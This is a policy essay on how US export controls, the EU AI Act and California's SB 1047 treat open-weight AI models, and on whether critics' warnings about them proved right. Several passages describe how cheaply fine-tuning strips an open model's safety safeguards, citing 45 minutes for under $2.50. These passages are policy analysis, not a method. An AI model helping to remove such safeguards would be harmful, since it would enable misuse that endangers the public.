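The bureau applied the same reasoning to closed models. If a closed model was less powerful than the best open one, exporting its weights needed no licence, even if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. For example, exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could require a licence if the best open model was weaker. If another developer then released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and power was measured by training compute, the control on the closed model would no longer apply.

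In January 2025 this made no difference, because the best open models were still below 10^26. If the rule had lasted, each more powerful open release above that line could have reduced the number of closed models under control. That would have benefited closed developers who wanted to export. But a government that wanted to keep its controls would have had a motive to discourage strong open releases, so the generous exemption might have come under pressure as open models improved.

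The predictions about this rule were never tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Export controls on models returned in a different form in June 2026, when the government used them against closed models from Anthropic. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* covers that dispute.

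### What advocacy changed and what the election changed

Biden never amended the order in response to the letter, and the September 2024 proposal kept the 10^26 threshold. Supporters of open models may have had more influence on NTIA, whose recommendation was close to what many of them had asked for. But NTIA had not drafted a restriction for them to oppose, and some of its reasons were practical objections it might have reached anyway.

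The 2024 election ended the reporting duty, almost certainly stopped the permanent rule, and led to the withdrawal of the export framework. If the Democrats had kept the White House, quarterly reports would probably have continued. But the policy of not restricting published model weights did not depend on the result, because Biden's officials had adopted it in July 2024 and kept to it in the export framework.

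The advocacy was also connected to the election. Horowitz told Axios in February 2024 that the firm was preparing political donations. In July he and Andreessen backed Trump, and that month's Republican platform promised to repeal the order. After the election, Casado was "cautiously optimistic", according to Fortune (2024). The investors helped the candidate who ended the order, but it would be hard to show that their support decided the election or the repeal.

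### Verdict: mistaken about the reports, premature about restrictions

The warning was mistaken about the reporting rule. Reporting did not prevent anyone from publishing weights, and the threshold was far above the models that the letter's signatories were releasing. No open model is known to have crossed the main threshold, but the warning would still have been wrong if one had, because crossing it would only have triggered a report.

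The fear that the order was a first step toward restrictions had some basis but was premature. The order directed officials to consider limits on publishing weights, and NTIA kept that option open. The administration then chose not to restrict open weights, and proposals to do so returned only under the next administration. The warning does not count as deflected, because neither the order nor the proposed reporting rule ever included a restriction on publishing weights for objections to remove.

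## The EU AI Act and its open-source exemptions

The European Union spent more than three years writing its AI Act, and the Act's treatment of open models changed at almost every stage. Most well-known warnings about it concern drafts that lawmakers later rewrote, so a warning from 2022 and one from 2023 may be about different rules.

### The first drafts

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. It had no exemption for open source, but it also had no rules for general-purpose models, so someone who published a model with no particular use in mind would have had few obligations.

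The Council, where member governments negotiate, added general-purpose AI to the draft Act in 2022. Under its drafts, the provider of a general-purpose system that could be used for a high-risk purpose would have had to meet many of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and cybersecurity. The position it adopted in December 2022 covered these systems however providers supplied them, "including as open source software".

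In *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive*, published in August 2022, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued that people who publish a model are badly placed to manage the risks of each use because they don't know what others will build with it. The company that turns the model into a product, he wrote, knows much more. He also feared that the proposed requirements would expose open developers to lawsuits, so fewer would publish and large technology companies would have more control over AI. He wanted the law to exempt open general-purpose models and regulate the products that companies built with them.

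The Council's final position exempted small and medium-sized companies. Other providers could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith. The requirements would not have applied until the Commission passed further rules. But an open developer too large for the exemption would still have had to either forbid all high-risk uses or take responsibility for uses it could not monitor.

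### Parliament's duties for foundation models

By early 2023 ChatGPT had made general-purpose models the main subject of dispute, and the European Parliament was drafting its own rules for what it called foundation models. On 28 April LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training datasets, warned Parliament in an open letter that releasing open-source AI in Europe could become impossible if the law made researchers monitor or control downstream use. LAION asked for duties proportionate to risk and for public supercomputers for training open models.

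Parliament's committees voted on 11 May and the full Parliament on 14 June. Its text exempted most free and open-source AI components but explicitly excluded foundation models from that exemption. Under its Article 28b, the provider of a foundation model had to meet these duties before release, even if it gave the model away under an open licence:

- reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document those it could not remove
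- check its data for bias and suitability
- keep performance, safety and cybersecurity at appropriate levels throughout the model's life, testing with independent experts
- write technical documentation, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

Parliament's text set no compute threshold, so a university's modest language model could owe the same duties as GPT-4. The text did not require providers to monitor users, but a duty lasting "throughout its lifecycle" is hard to meet for a provider who has given away the weights. LAION's fear was reasonable, though the provision about documenting remaining risks suggests Parliament did not expect providers to eliminate every risk.

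Two days after the committee vote, a blogger writing as Delos Prime published *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software*, which spread widely. The post predicted that the Act would penalise American open-source developers, and hosts such as GitHub, if unlicensed models became available in Europe. Parliament's text applied to foreign providers, but it required registration rather than a licence. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) stated that making free and open-source components available on open repositories did not count as placing them on the market. Some doubt remained about foundation models, because Parliament had excluded them from the open-source exemption, but the text gave little support to the claim that GitHub would be liable for models its users uploaded.

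In July, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION, Creative Commons and two other organisations published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked lawmakers to state explicitly that collaborating on an open project or hosting it would not trigger the Act's duties, to allow limited testing in real conditions, and to make the foundation-model rules proportionate to the model. They considered some duties, such as the mandatory use of outside experts, too expensive for small open projects. This warning stayed closer to the Act's text than any other. Jeremy Howard's licensing essay, from the same month, went further and suggested that the Act might effectively ban open foundation models.

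### Mistral and the three governments

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text. By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards tiered rules, with the strictest duties for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models of any size. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a "model card" describing each model and its limits, and would at first face no penalties for breaking a code. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, so the Act should regulate applications.

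Mistral had been making the same argument. Luca Bertuzzi reported for Euractiv that month that the company was behind much of the resistance. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, led its lobbying and was telling people that the Act could kill the company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued publicly on X for strict safety rules for products. He expected that companies selling those products would then demand reliable models from developers like his.

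Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, gave a fuller account in *Trojan horses* (2024). It reported that O had helped organise a June 2023 open letter in which more than 150 executives, many from large European companies, attacked Parliament's text. It also found that Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had good access to their governments, and that the two companies' demands overlapped with those of American technology companies that had less sympathy in Paris and Berlin.

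O's warning does not match the draft he opposed, because the only model Mistral had published by then was far below the strictest tier. He may have been thinking of models Mistral planned to build. In February 2024, Mistral released its most capable model, Mistral Large, without publishing its weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Negotiators had already reached a deal on the Act, but Parliament had not yet held its final vote. Several members of Parliament complained that they had made concessions to help a European champion of open source.

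In the December 2023 compromise, Parliament kept binding duties for models. The governments got light duties for most models, an exemption for open source, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP below which the safety duties would not normally apply.

### What the final Act waives

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It treats models, which are trained networks, separately from systems, which are things people use, such as a chatbot with a model inside it.

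Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are supplied for a high-risk use, fall under the bans in Article 5, or are subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Providers of open-source image generators must therefore do this too.

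Articles 53(2) and 54(6) waive three duties for open models and leave two in place. The waiver ends if a model enters the systemic-risk tier.

| Duty of a general-purpose model's provider | Open model below the systemic-risk tier | Open model in the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Waived | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Waived | Applies |
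| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Waived | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Does not arise | Applies |

Recitals 102 to 104 give the reasoning. Recital 102 says that open models support research and growth, and that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information about usage has already been highly transparent. Recital 103 denies the exemption to developers who charge for a model or make money from it in certain other ways, but says that putting a component in an open repository does not in itself count as making money. Recital 104 explains that the two remaining duties still apply because published weights do not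 show what data the developer used or whether the developer respected copyright.

For general-purpose models below the systemic-risk tier, the exemption excuses open developers only from paperwork, because the Act sets no safety duties for these models, whether open or closed. A developer that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still lawfully publish its weights if it does the paperwork.

### What counts as free and open

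The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these articles. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The chapter usually does not apply to models trained with much less compute.

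A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission lists restrictions that disqualify a model: research-only or non-commercial terms, a ban on redistribution, separate licences for particular commercial uses, and extra licensing once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. The Commission names no company, but Meta's licences for Llama, which Meta calls open source, include a user limit of this kind. On the Commission's reading, Meta would have to produce the full documentation even for a small Llama model.

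The guidelines are less clear about safety terms. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use except attribution and a duty to share under comparable terms. A later paragraph lets developers forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. Developers with a list of prohibited uses will probably rely on the later paragraph, but it is unclear how long such a list can be.

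The exemption allows more commercial activity than some developers feared. A developer loses it by offering the model free to academics but charging businesses, by requiring users to buy support to get access, or by hosting the model only on its own site and charging for access or showing advertisements there. Requiring personal data in exchange for access generally counts as payment too. But the developer may sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the model itself remains free. A company can therefore publish a model's weights for anyone to download and also sell access through its own API, as Mistral and DeepSeek do.

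People who modify a model seldom take on duties of their own. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens takes

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^8) ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

which is around 50,000 times too little. This protects the thousands of hobbyists and companies who adapt open models. It also means that someone can strip out a model's safeguards without becoming a provider under the Act.

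### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Published weights make a model easier to inspect, but they don't stop a capable model from helping someone plan a cyberattack. The Commission therefore holds that an open licence does not by itself exempt a provider in the top tier. When a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or the developer knows it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. According to its summary of the guidelines, the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the top tier if it matches the most advanced models.

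Unlike the licensing schemes proposed in the United States, the Act does not require approval before release. The developer assesses the risks itself and is accountable for the result. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may sign it or show that they comply in another way.

The Code makes some allowance for open weights. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish or delete them, and not at all if a more capable model is already available to download. The Code's safety requirements are harder to meet with open weights. It expects safeguards to withstand attack, including by fine-tuning, and developers to take their release plans into account. If Casper and colleagues are right that no safeguard survives enough fine-tuning, a developer can publish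 a top-tier model only if its risk would be acceptable without safeguards. A model with modest abilities would easily meet that standard, but one that can carry out serious cyberattacks may be unable to. The Act does not ban open weights, but above 10^25 FLOP it could keep a dangerous model's weights private, which is the closest the final law comes to the warnings of 2023.

Llama 3.1 405B is the best-documented open model above the threshold. Because it was released before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 2, whose weights were released in August 2025, used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 2 had been available as a closed model since 2024, so the 2027 deadline probably applies to it too. Developers often don't publish the figures needed to tell which newer open models exceed the threshold.

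### Who signed the Code

On 1 August 2025 the Commission listed 26 signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta had refused two weeks earlier. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, and predicted that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and the companies hoping to build on them. Meta must still comply with the Act. Under the guidelines, a company that has not signed the Code has to explain how it complies and may face more requests for information. Meta has since signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要*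 (2026), a Chinese commentary.

### Meta's licences and the European Union

The clearest case of an open release that excluded the EU also came from Meta. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September, its terms gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal versions. People in the EU could still use products that others had built with those versions elsewhere. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same restriction, which covered the whole family because every Llama 4 model is multimodal.

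Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and whether it could train on its European users' posts, though many people blamed the AI Act. A month earlier, the Irish data protection regulator had asked Meta to pause its plans to train on those posts.

Meta's releases support this explanation. In the same month that it announced the exclusion, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, although that model was well above the AI Act's threshold. Two months later it withheld the two multimodal Llama 3.2 models from Europe but released the small text-only ones there. The larger multimodal model was based on a text model with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. A company worried mainly about the AI Act would have done roughly the opposite. The explanation is weaker for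 Llama 4, because by then Meta was about to resume training on European posts and did not publicly explain why the exclusion remained.

Data protection seems to be a wider obstacle. A study reported in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) found that companies had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language model releases in Europe, compared with the United States, and attributed this to data protection rules. The figure covers advanced models generally, so it does not show how many open releases Europe missed.

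The Chinese technology company Tencent released its open-weight model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 under a licence that excludes the EU. Some later Hunyuan licences also exclude Britain and South Korea. Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active parameters and was trained on 7 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the safety duties would not have applied to it. Tencent is not known to have given a reason for the exclusions. It may have wanted to avoid the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary, or European law in general.

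### How Mistral and Chinese developers release in Europe

Mistral, which the Act was supposed to kill, has signed the Code and kept publishing weights since the Act came into force. Its terms have not always been open. It released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 for research and non-commercial use only, which would fail the Commission's test. In December 2025 it published its flagship, Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0, a standard free licence. That model has 41 billion active parameters, so by the rule of thumb it would reach the top tier only after about 41 trillion training tokens.

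Most leading Chinese developers have not followed Tencent in excluding Europe. DeepSeek released V3's successors and R1 under the permissive MIT licence, and Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Neither licence excludes Europe. European regulators have acted against DeepSeek over its app. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The model weights stayed online, and anyone in Italy could run them without sending data to China.

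European companies have adopted these models. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its product-management software, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% after moving to DeepSeek-V3. It attributes the shift to price and to fear that the United States might cut off access to closed models. Huxiu also claims that every frontier Chinese model with 70 billion or more parameters is subject to the full systemic-risk duties. The Act contains no such cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3 is below the compute threshold despite having far more than 70 billion parameters.

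### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

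The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the safety questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release. A separate set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies, including those that had published no summary of their training data.

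The open-source exemption does not cover the summary, so some of those 30 may well publish open models. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) points out that the Commission has not released the full list. When Euractiv asked Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, neither replied immediately. The rule that open developers are most likely to be breaking is therefore a copyright rule, which few of the warnings about safety regulation mentioned.

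On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this the sharpest instrument in the Act. Regnier was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which run on closed models. The power would be much weaker against an open model, because the Commission could only stop the developer from distributing further copies.

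No public action has yet targeted an open release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The AI Office also has limited capacity, with about 40 people in its safety unit, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). However, pressure for stronger enforcement is building. In November, campaigners, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market.

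The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, is not known to have changed the open-source exemptions. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that it delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products until August 2028. This gives more time to anyone who builds a high-risk product on an open model. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Article 2(12) does not exempt open-source systems from the Act's bans, so an open licence does not protect such a system. The ban clearly covers tools built for this purpose, but it is less clear what it requires of someone who published a general image model that others have modified.

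### Verdicts on the warnings

| Warning | Text it addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Engler, August 2022: requirements on open general-purpose models would deter developers | Council drafts of 2022 | Deflected |
| LAION, April 2023: controlling downstream use could make open release impossible | Parliament's draft | Deflected for most models, untested above 10^25 FLOP |
| Delos Prime, May 2023: the Act would penalise US hosts and unlicensed open models | Parliament's committee text | Mistaken |
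| Howard, July 2023: the Act might effectively ban open foundation models | Parliament's position | Mistaken about a general ban, untested above 10^25 FLOP |
| GitHub, Hugging Face and others, July 2023: the duties were out of proportion for open projects | Parliament's position | Deflected |
| Cédric O, autumn 2023: the Act could kill Mistral | Negotiators' drafts | Mistaken |
| Meta, July 2025: the Code would hold back frontier models in Europe | Code of Practice | Untested |

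The "deflected" verdicts are based on actual clauses. The Council's text explicitly covered open-source systems and Parliament's covered openly licensed foundation models, and the final Act narrowed both after objections. It is harder to establish who deserves credit for the changes. The July 2023 paper recommended clarity about repositories and duties that varied with the model, and the Act has both, but by December three governments were pressing for even weaker rules. Engler's fear of lawsuits is a separate matter because the Act sets no rules on civil liability, though some members of Parliament now want to add them.

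Howard's warning is the hardest to judge. Parliament's version would have been expensive for a small open project, but a developer could have met its requirements and still published its model. The ban he feared could still arise in practice for the most capable models if the Commission decides that safeguards users can remove do not count.

None of these warnings has come true so far. Meta did withhold open models from Europe, but the evidence suggests that data protection law was the reason. Tencent's exclusion cannot count as support for the warnings without a stated reason or some other link to the Act.

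## California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take precautions against misuse. Both houses of the California legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Many critics warned that the bill would end open releases of advanced models, but they were not all responding to the same version. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions, and legislators rewrote the clauses that mattered most to developers of open models in June and again in August.

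### The text of February 2024

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 and any others likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. It also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability. The bill set no minimum cost. Because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, the benchmark clauses would have gradually covered smaller developers, including open ones using far fewer than 10^26 operations.

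Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that made it much easier to cause any of these harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
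- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. This rule suited open models, which anyone can fine-tune, but it made the determination harder to reach. A developer could also make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had a determination, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities.

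A developer that made the determination would have had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. It would then have been exempt from most of the bill's other duties and could have published the weights. For a developer that did not make the determination, four duties would have made publication difficult or impossible.

The best-known provision required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody, control or possession "of a person". If "a person" meant the developer, the duty covered only the developer's own copies, but if it meant anyone, no developer could publish weights and comply. The drafters probably chose such a general word because the same definition applied to companies that run computing clusters, but a cautious lawyer would not have relied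 on that explanation.

The developer also had to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop anyone from causing a critical harm with the model or a derivative, and to set reasonable requirements for people who made derivatives. A derivative was any copy, modified or not, and the original developer remained responsible for it no matter how much anyone fine-tuned it.

The third duty seems to have attracted less attention, although it was harder to reconcile with open weights. It required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards periodically, as far as reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. Users of an open model can do both, so its developer could comply only if a court interpreted the reasonableness standard generously.

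Finally, the developer could not release a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use it, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm.

The state attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If harm had occurred or was imminent, a court could also order the developer to delete the model's weights.

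A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would have reviewed developers' certificates and advised the attorney general. It could not have approved or blocked models, so the bill did not create a licensing system. But developers without a safety determination would have had to follow the division's guidance and meet its criteria for their safety plans, so officials could have tightened the rules without another vote. The division would also have appointed a committee on open-source AI, whose tasks included advising on tax credits for open-source developers below the threshold.

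### Howard's distinction between release and deployment

Jeremy Howard, who had made the most complete argument against licensing in 2023, also made the most complete argument against SB 1047. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), published on 17 June, analysed the 5 June version of the bill. Howard distinguished between releasing a model (making its weights and code available) and deploying it (running a system that uses them). He argued that weights are a list of numbers and can do no harm until someone connects them to something. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deploy their best models without releasing them, so a rule about release would affect their open competitors. He recommended regulating only deployment.

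The bill defined an AI model as a system that works out how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Howard thought this left out base models, which developers train only to predict missing words, and that the bill would therefore cover almost no large models. But if legislators or courts extended it to base models, he wrote, it would block all large open-source development, because nobody can show in advance that such an adaptable tool is safe. He had given the same reason in 2023.

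Howard's example was Qwen 2 72B, an open model from Alibaba. Its answer to a question about detention camps in Xinjiang called them a complete lie. Other developers fine-tuned it into Dolphin, using about 0.03% of the original training time, and Dolphin's answer described the internment of an estimated one million or more people. Under the bill's 5 June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a copy until someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original compute. Alibaba would therefore have been responsible for Dolphin, even though Dolphin's answers contradicted Qwen's on the subjects Alibaba had been most careful about. Howard expected such a law to drive open development out of California and make Americans more dependent on Chinese models.

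The first half of Howard's argument depends on a strained reading of the bill's definition. A base model produces text, which can influence the world. The bill's main threshold also measured training compute, so it would have made little sense to leave out the models on which developers spend nearly all of that compute. Howard later added a note saying that the Assembly's privacy committee had told him the definition was originally meant for systems.

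The second half repeats a weakness of his 2023 essay, because the bill did not require developers to prove that a model was safe in every use. It concerned a few catastrophic capabilities, and a developer that could not rule them out could still release the model with reasonable safeguards if no unreasonable risk remained. But the Dolphin example is good evidence for Howard's narrower point that a developer can build safeguards into a system but not into a model. He was replying to an open letter in which Wiener had written that a developer who found a dangerous capability would have to "install reasonable safeguards". If Howard was right, a developer that found such a capability could not safely publish the weights.

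### The other warnings

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun also criticized the bill in June, around the time of the 5 June amendments. Ng argued in his newsletter that no developer could ensure its model would never be used to cause damage on the scale the bill described, and that the bill would stifle open-source developers in particular. LeCun, then at Meta, wrote on X that making developers liable for bad uses of products built on their technology would stop the distribution of open-source AI.

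A state Assembly committee then rewrote much of the bill, and the new version appeared on 20 June. Later that month, Meta told Wiener in a letter that the bill would endanger the open models that start-ups rely on. In a reply to a letter from Wiener that summer, Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs".

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists that claim as a misreading of the bill. The firm had a small point, because the June text set the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and gave no dollar figure. But the bill's main threshold paired 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million. At that rate, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, which is more than any small start-up spends on adapting someone else's model.

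Three more warnings came in early August, when the 3 July version of the bill was current. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that the bill would harm open-source development. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), she reasoned that people would be reluctant to build on a model that its developer might have to shut down, and that academic and public research would suffer most. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued that liability for downstream misuse would lead developers to stop releasing open models. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, warned legislators in a joint letter that the bill could harm the open-source community, but they did not predict the end of open releases.

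Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill, although OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. Anthropic gave measured support after legislators adopted some of its suggestions. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton disagreed with Li. Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and argued that releasing a dangerous open model could do irreversible harm.

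Li's claim about the shutdown clause is the hardest of these to judge. The June rewrite limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and derivatives included unmodified copies. But it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings concedes that this could have caused confusion, but claims that earlier versions had unambiguously required developer control. The phrase "of a person" in the February text does not support that claim. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, stated plainly that developers needed to be able to shut down only models "they themselves control". Li's reading was possible under the July wording, but it contradicted what the legislators had said they meant.

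### How legislators changed the bill

The table shows the changes that mattered most to open developers. The earliest comes from the 16 April version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) reproduces the final text.

| Date (2024) | Old clause | New clause | Who had objected | What changed for an open developer |
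|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Developers must decide whether they can make a safety determination | The determination is optional, and the bill excuses good-faith errors that developers report in time | No named critic | An honest mistake is less dangerous |
| By 5 June | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" that there is none | No named critic | An exemption is somewhat easier to get |
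| By 5 June | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute | No named critic | Smaller developers are clearly outside the bill |
| 5 June | Full shutdown may include other people's copies | Full shutdown leaves out models obtained under a standard open licence | Supporters of open source | Publishing weights no longer conflicts with the shutdown duty |
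| June | A fine-tuned copy remains a derivative indefinitely | Responsibility passes at 25% of the original compute, then at 3 × 10^25 operations | Open-source developers | Someone else answers for heavily retrained copies |
| 20 June | Developers can certify their own exemption | No exemption, so every covered model needs a risk assessment | California Chamber of Commerce | The developer loses a way out, but no longer has to judge a model before it exists |
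| August | Shutdown of "a covered model" | Shutdown of a covered model "controlled by a developer" | Fei-Fei Li and others | Published copies are clearly outside the duty |
| August | Fine-tuning line set in operations only | Fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | Open-source developers | People who adapt models cheaply have no duties |
| August | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it | Researchers at Caltech, among others | The law judges the developer's conduct, not its confidence in the result |
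| August | False certificates are perjury | Ordinary civil liability for false statements | Y Combinator, a start-up investor | No criminal penalty |
| August | Fines possible before any harm | Most fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | Less financial risk from a paperwork failure |

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* links the 5 June shutdown amendment to open-model supporters' worry that only closed developers could comply. According to Kohler, Wiener described the $10 million threshold and the words "controlled by the developer" as responses to the open-source community. A LegiPlex comparison of drafts shows the switch to "reasonable assurance".

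The most important change in August was probably the one that replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Critics had often claimed that developers would have to guarantee their models were safe, and the Caltech researchers called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". According to Brookings, the bill already stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. But a developer still had to vouch for a result, including how copies it would never see would behave. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, depends on what a sensible developer would have done.

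Changing the perjury clause made less practical difference. Y Combinator had promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener had replied that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," and under California law a person commits perjury only by knowingly stating something false.

The $10 million threshold would mainly have protected people who fine-tune models, not those who publish them, although it has sometimes been described as protection for open-source developers. A hobbyist who spent $5,000 adapting a model would have had no duties under the bill, and any responsibility for the risk would have stayed with the original developer.

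Some of the June changes made the bill stricter. The committee thought the word "refrain" arguably required developers only to try not to release a dangerous model, so it replaced the word with a clear prohibition. It also added a rule that, from 2028, developers would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. This was the closest the bill came to licensing, though with a private auditor instead of a regulator. An auditor worried about its reputation might have been as reluctant to approve open weights as a cautious official. The final text replaced the certificate with an annual audit. In August, legislators also removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. They kept the Board of Frontier Models, which the committee had added in June to supervise the division, and the final text expanded it from five members to nine, including one from the open-source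 community.

### Who answers for a copy with its safeguards removed

By September, the warning with the most substance was about liability. For example, suppose a firm spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, tests it, and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads the model, fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses requests, and uses it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

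Removing an open model's safeguards did not take much money or skill. Brookings reports that people could do it to leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted the same problem in June. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, while leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion. If so, the fine-tuning data would equal about one 65-millionth of the training data. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee the safety of every copy when others could use as many as 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it.

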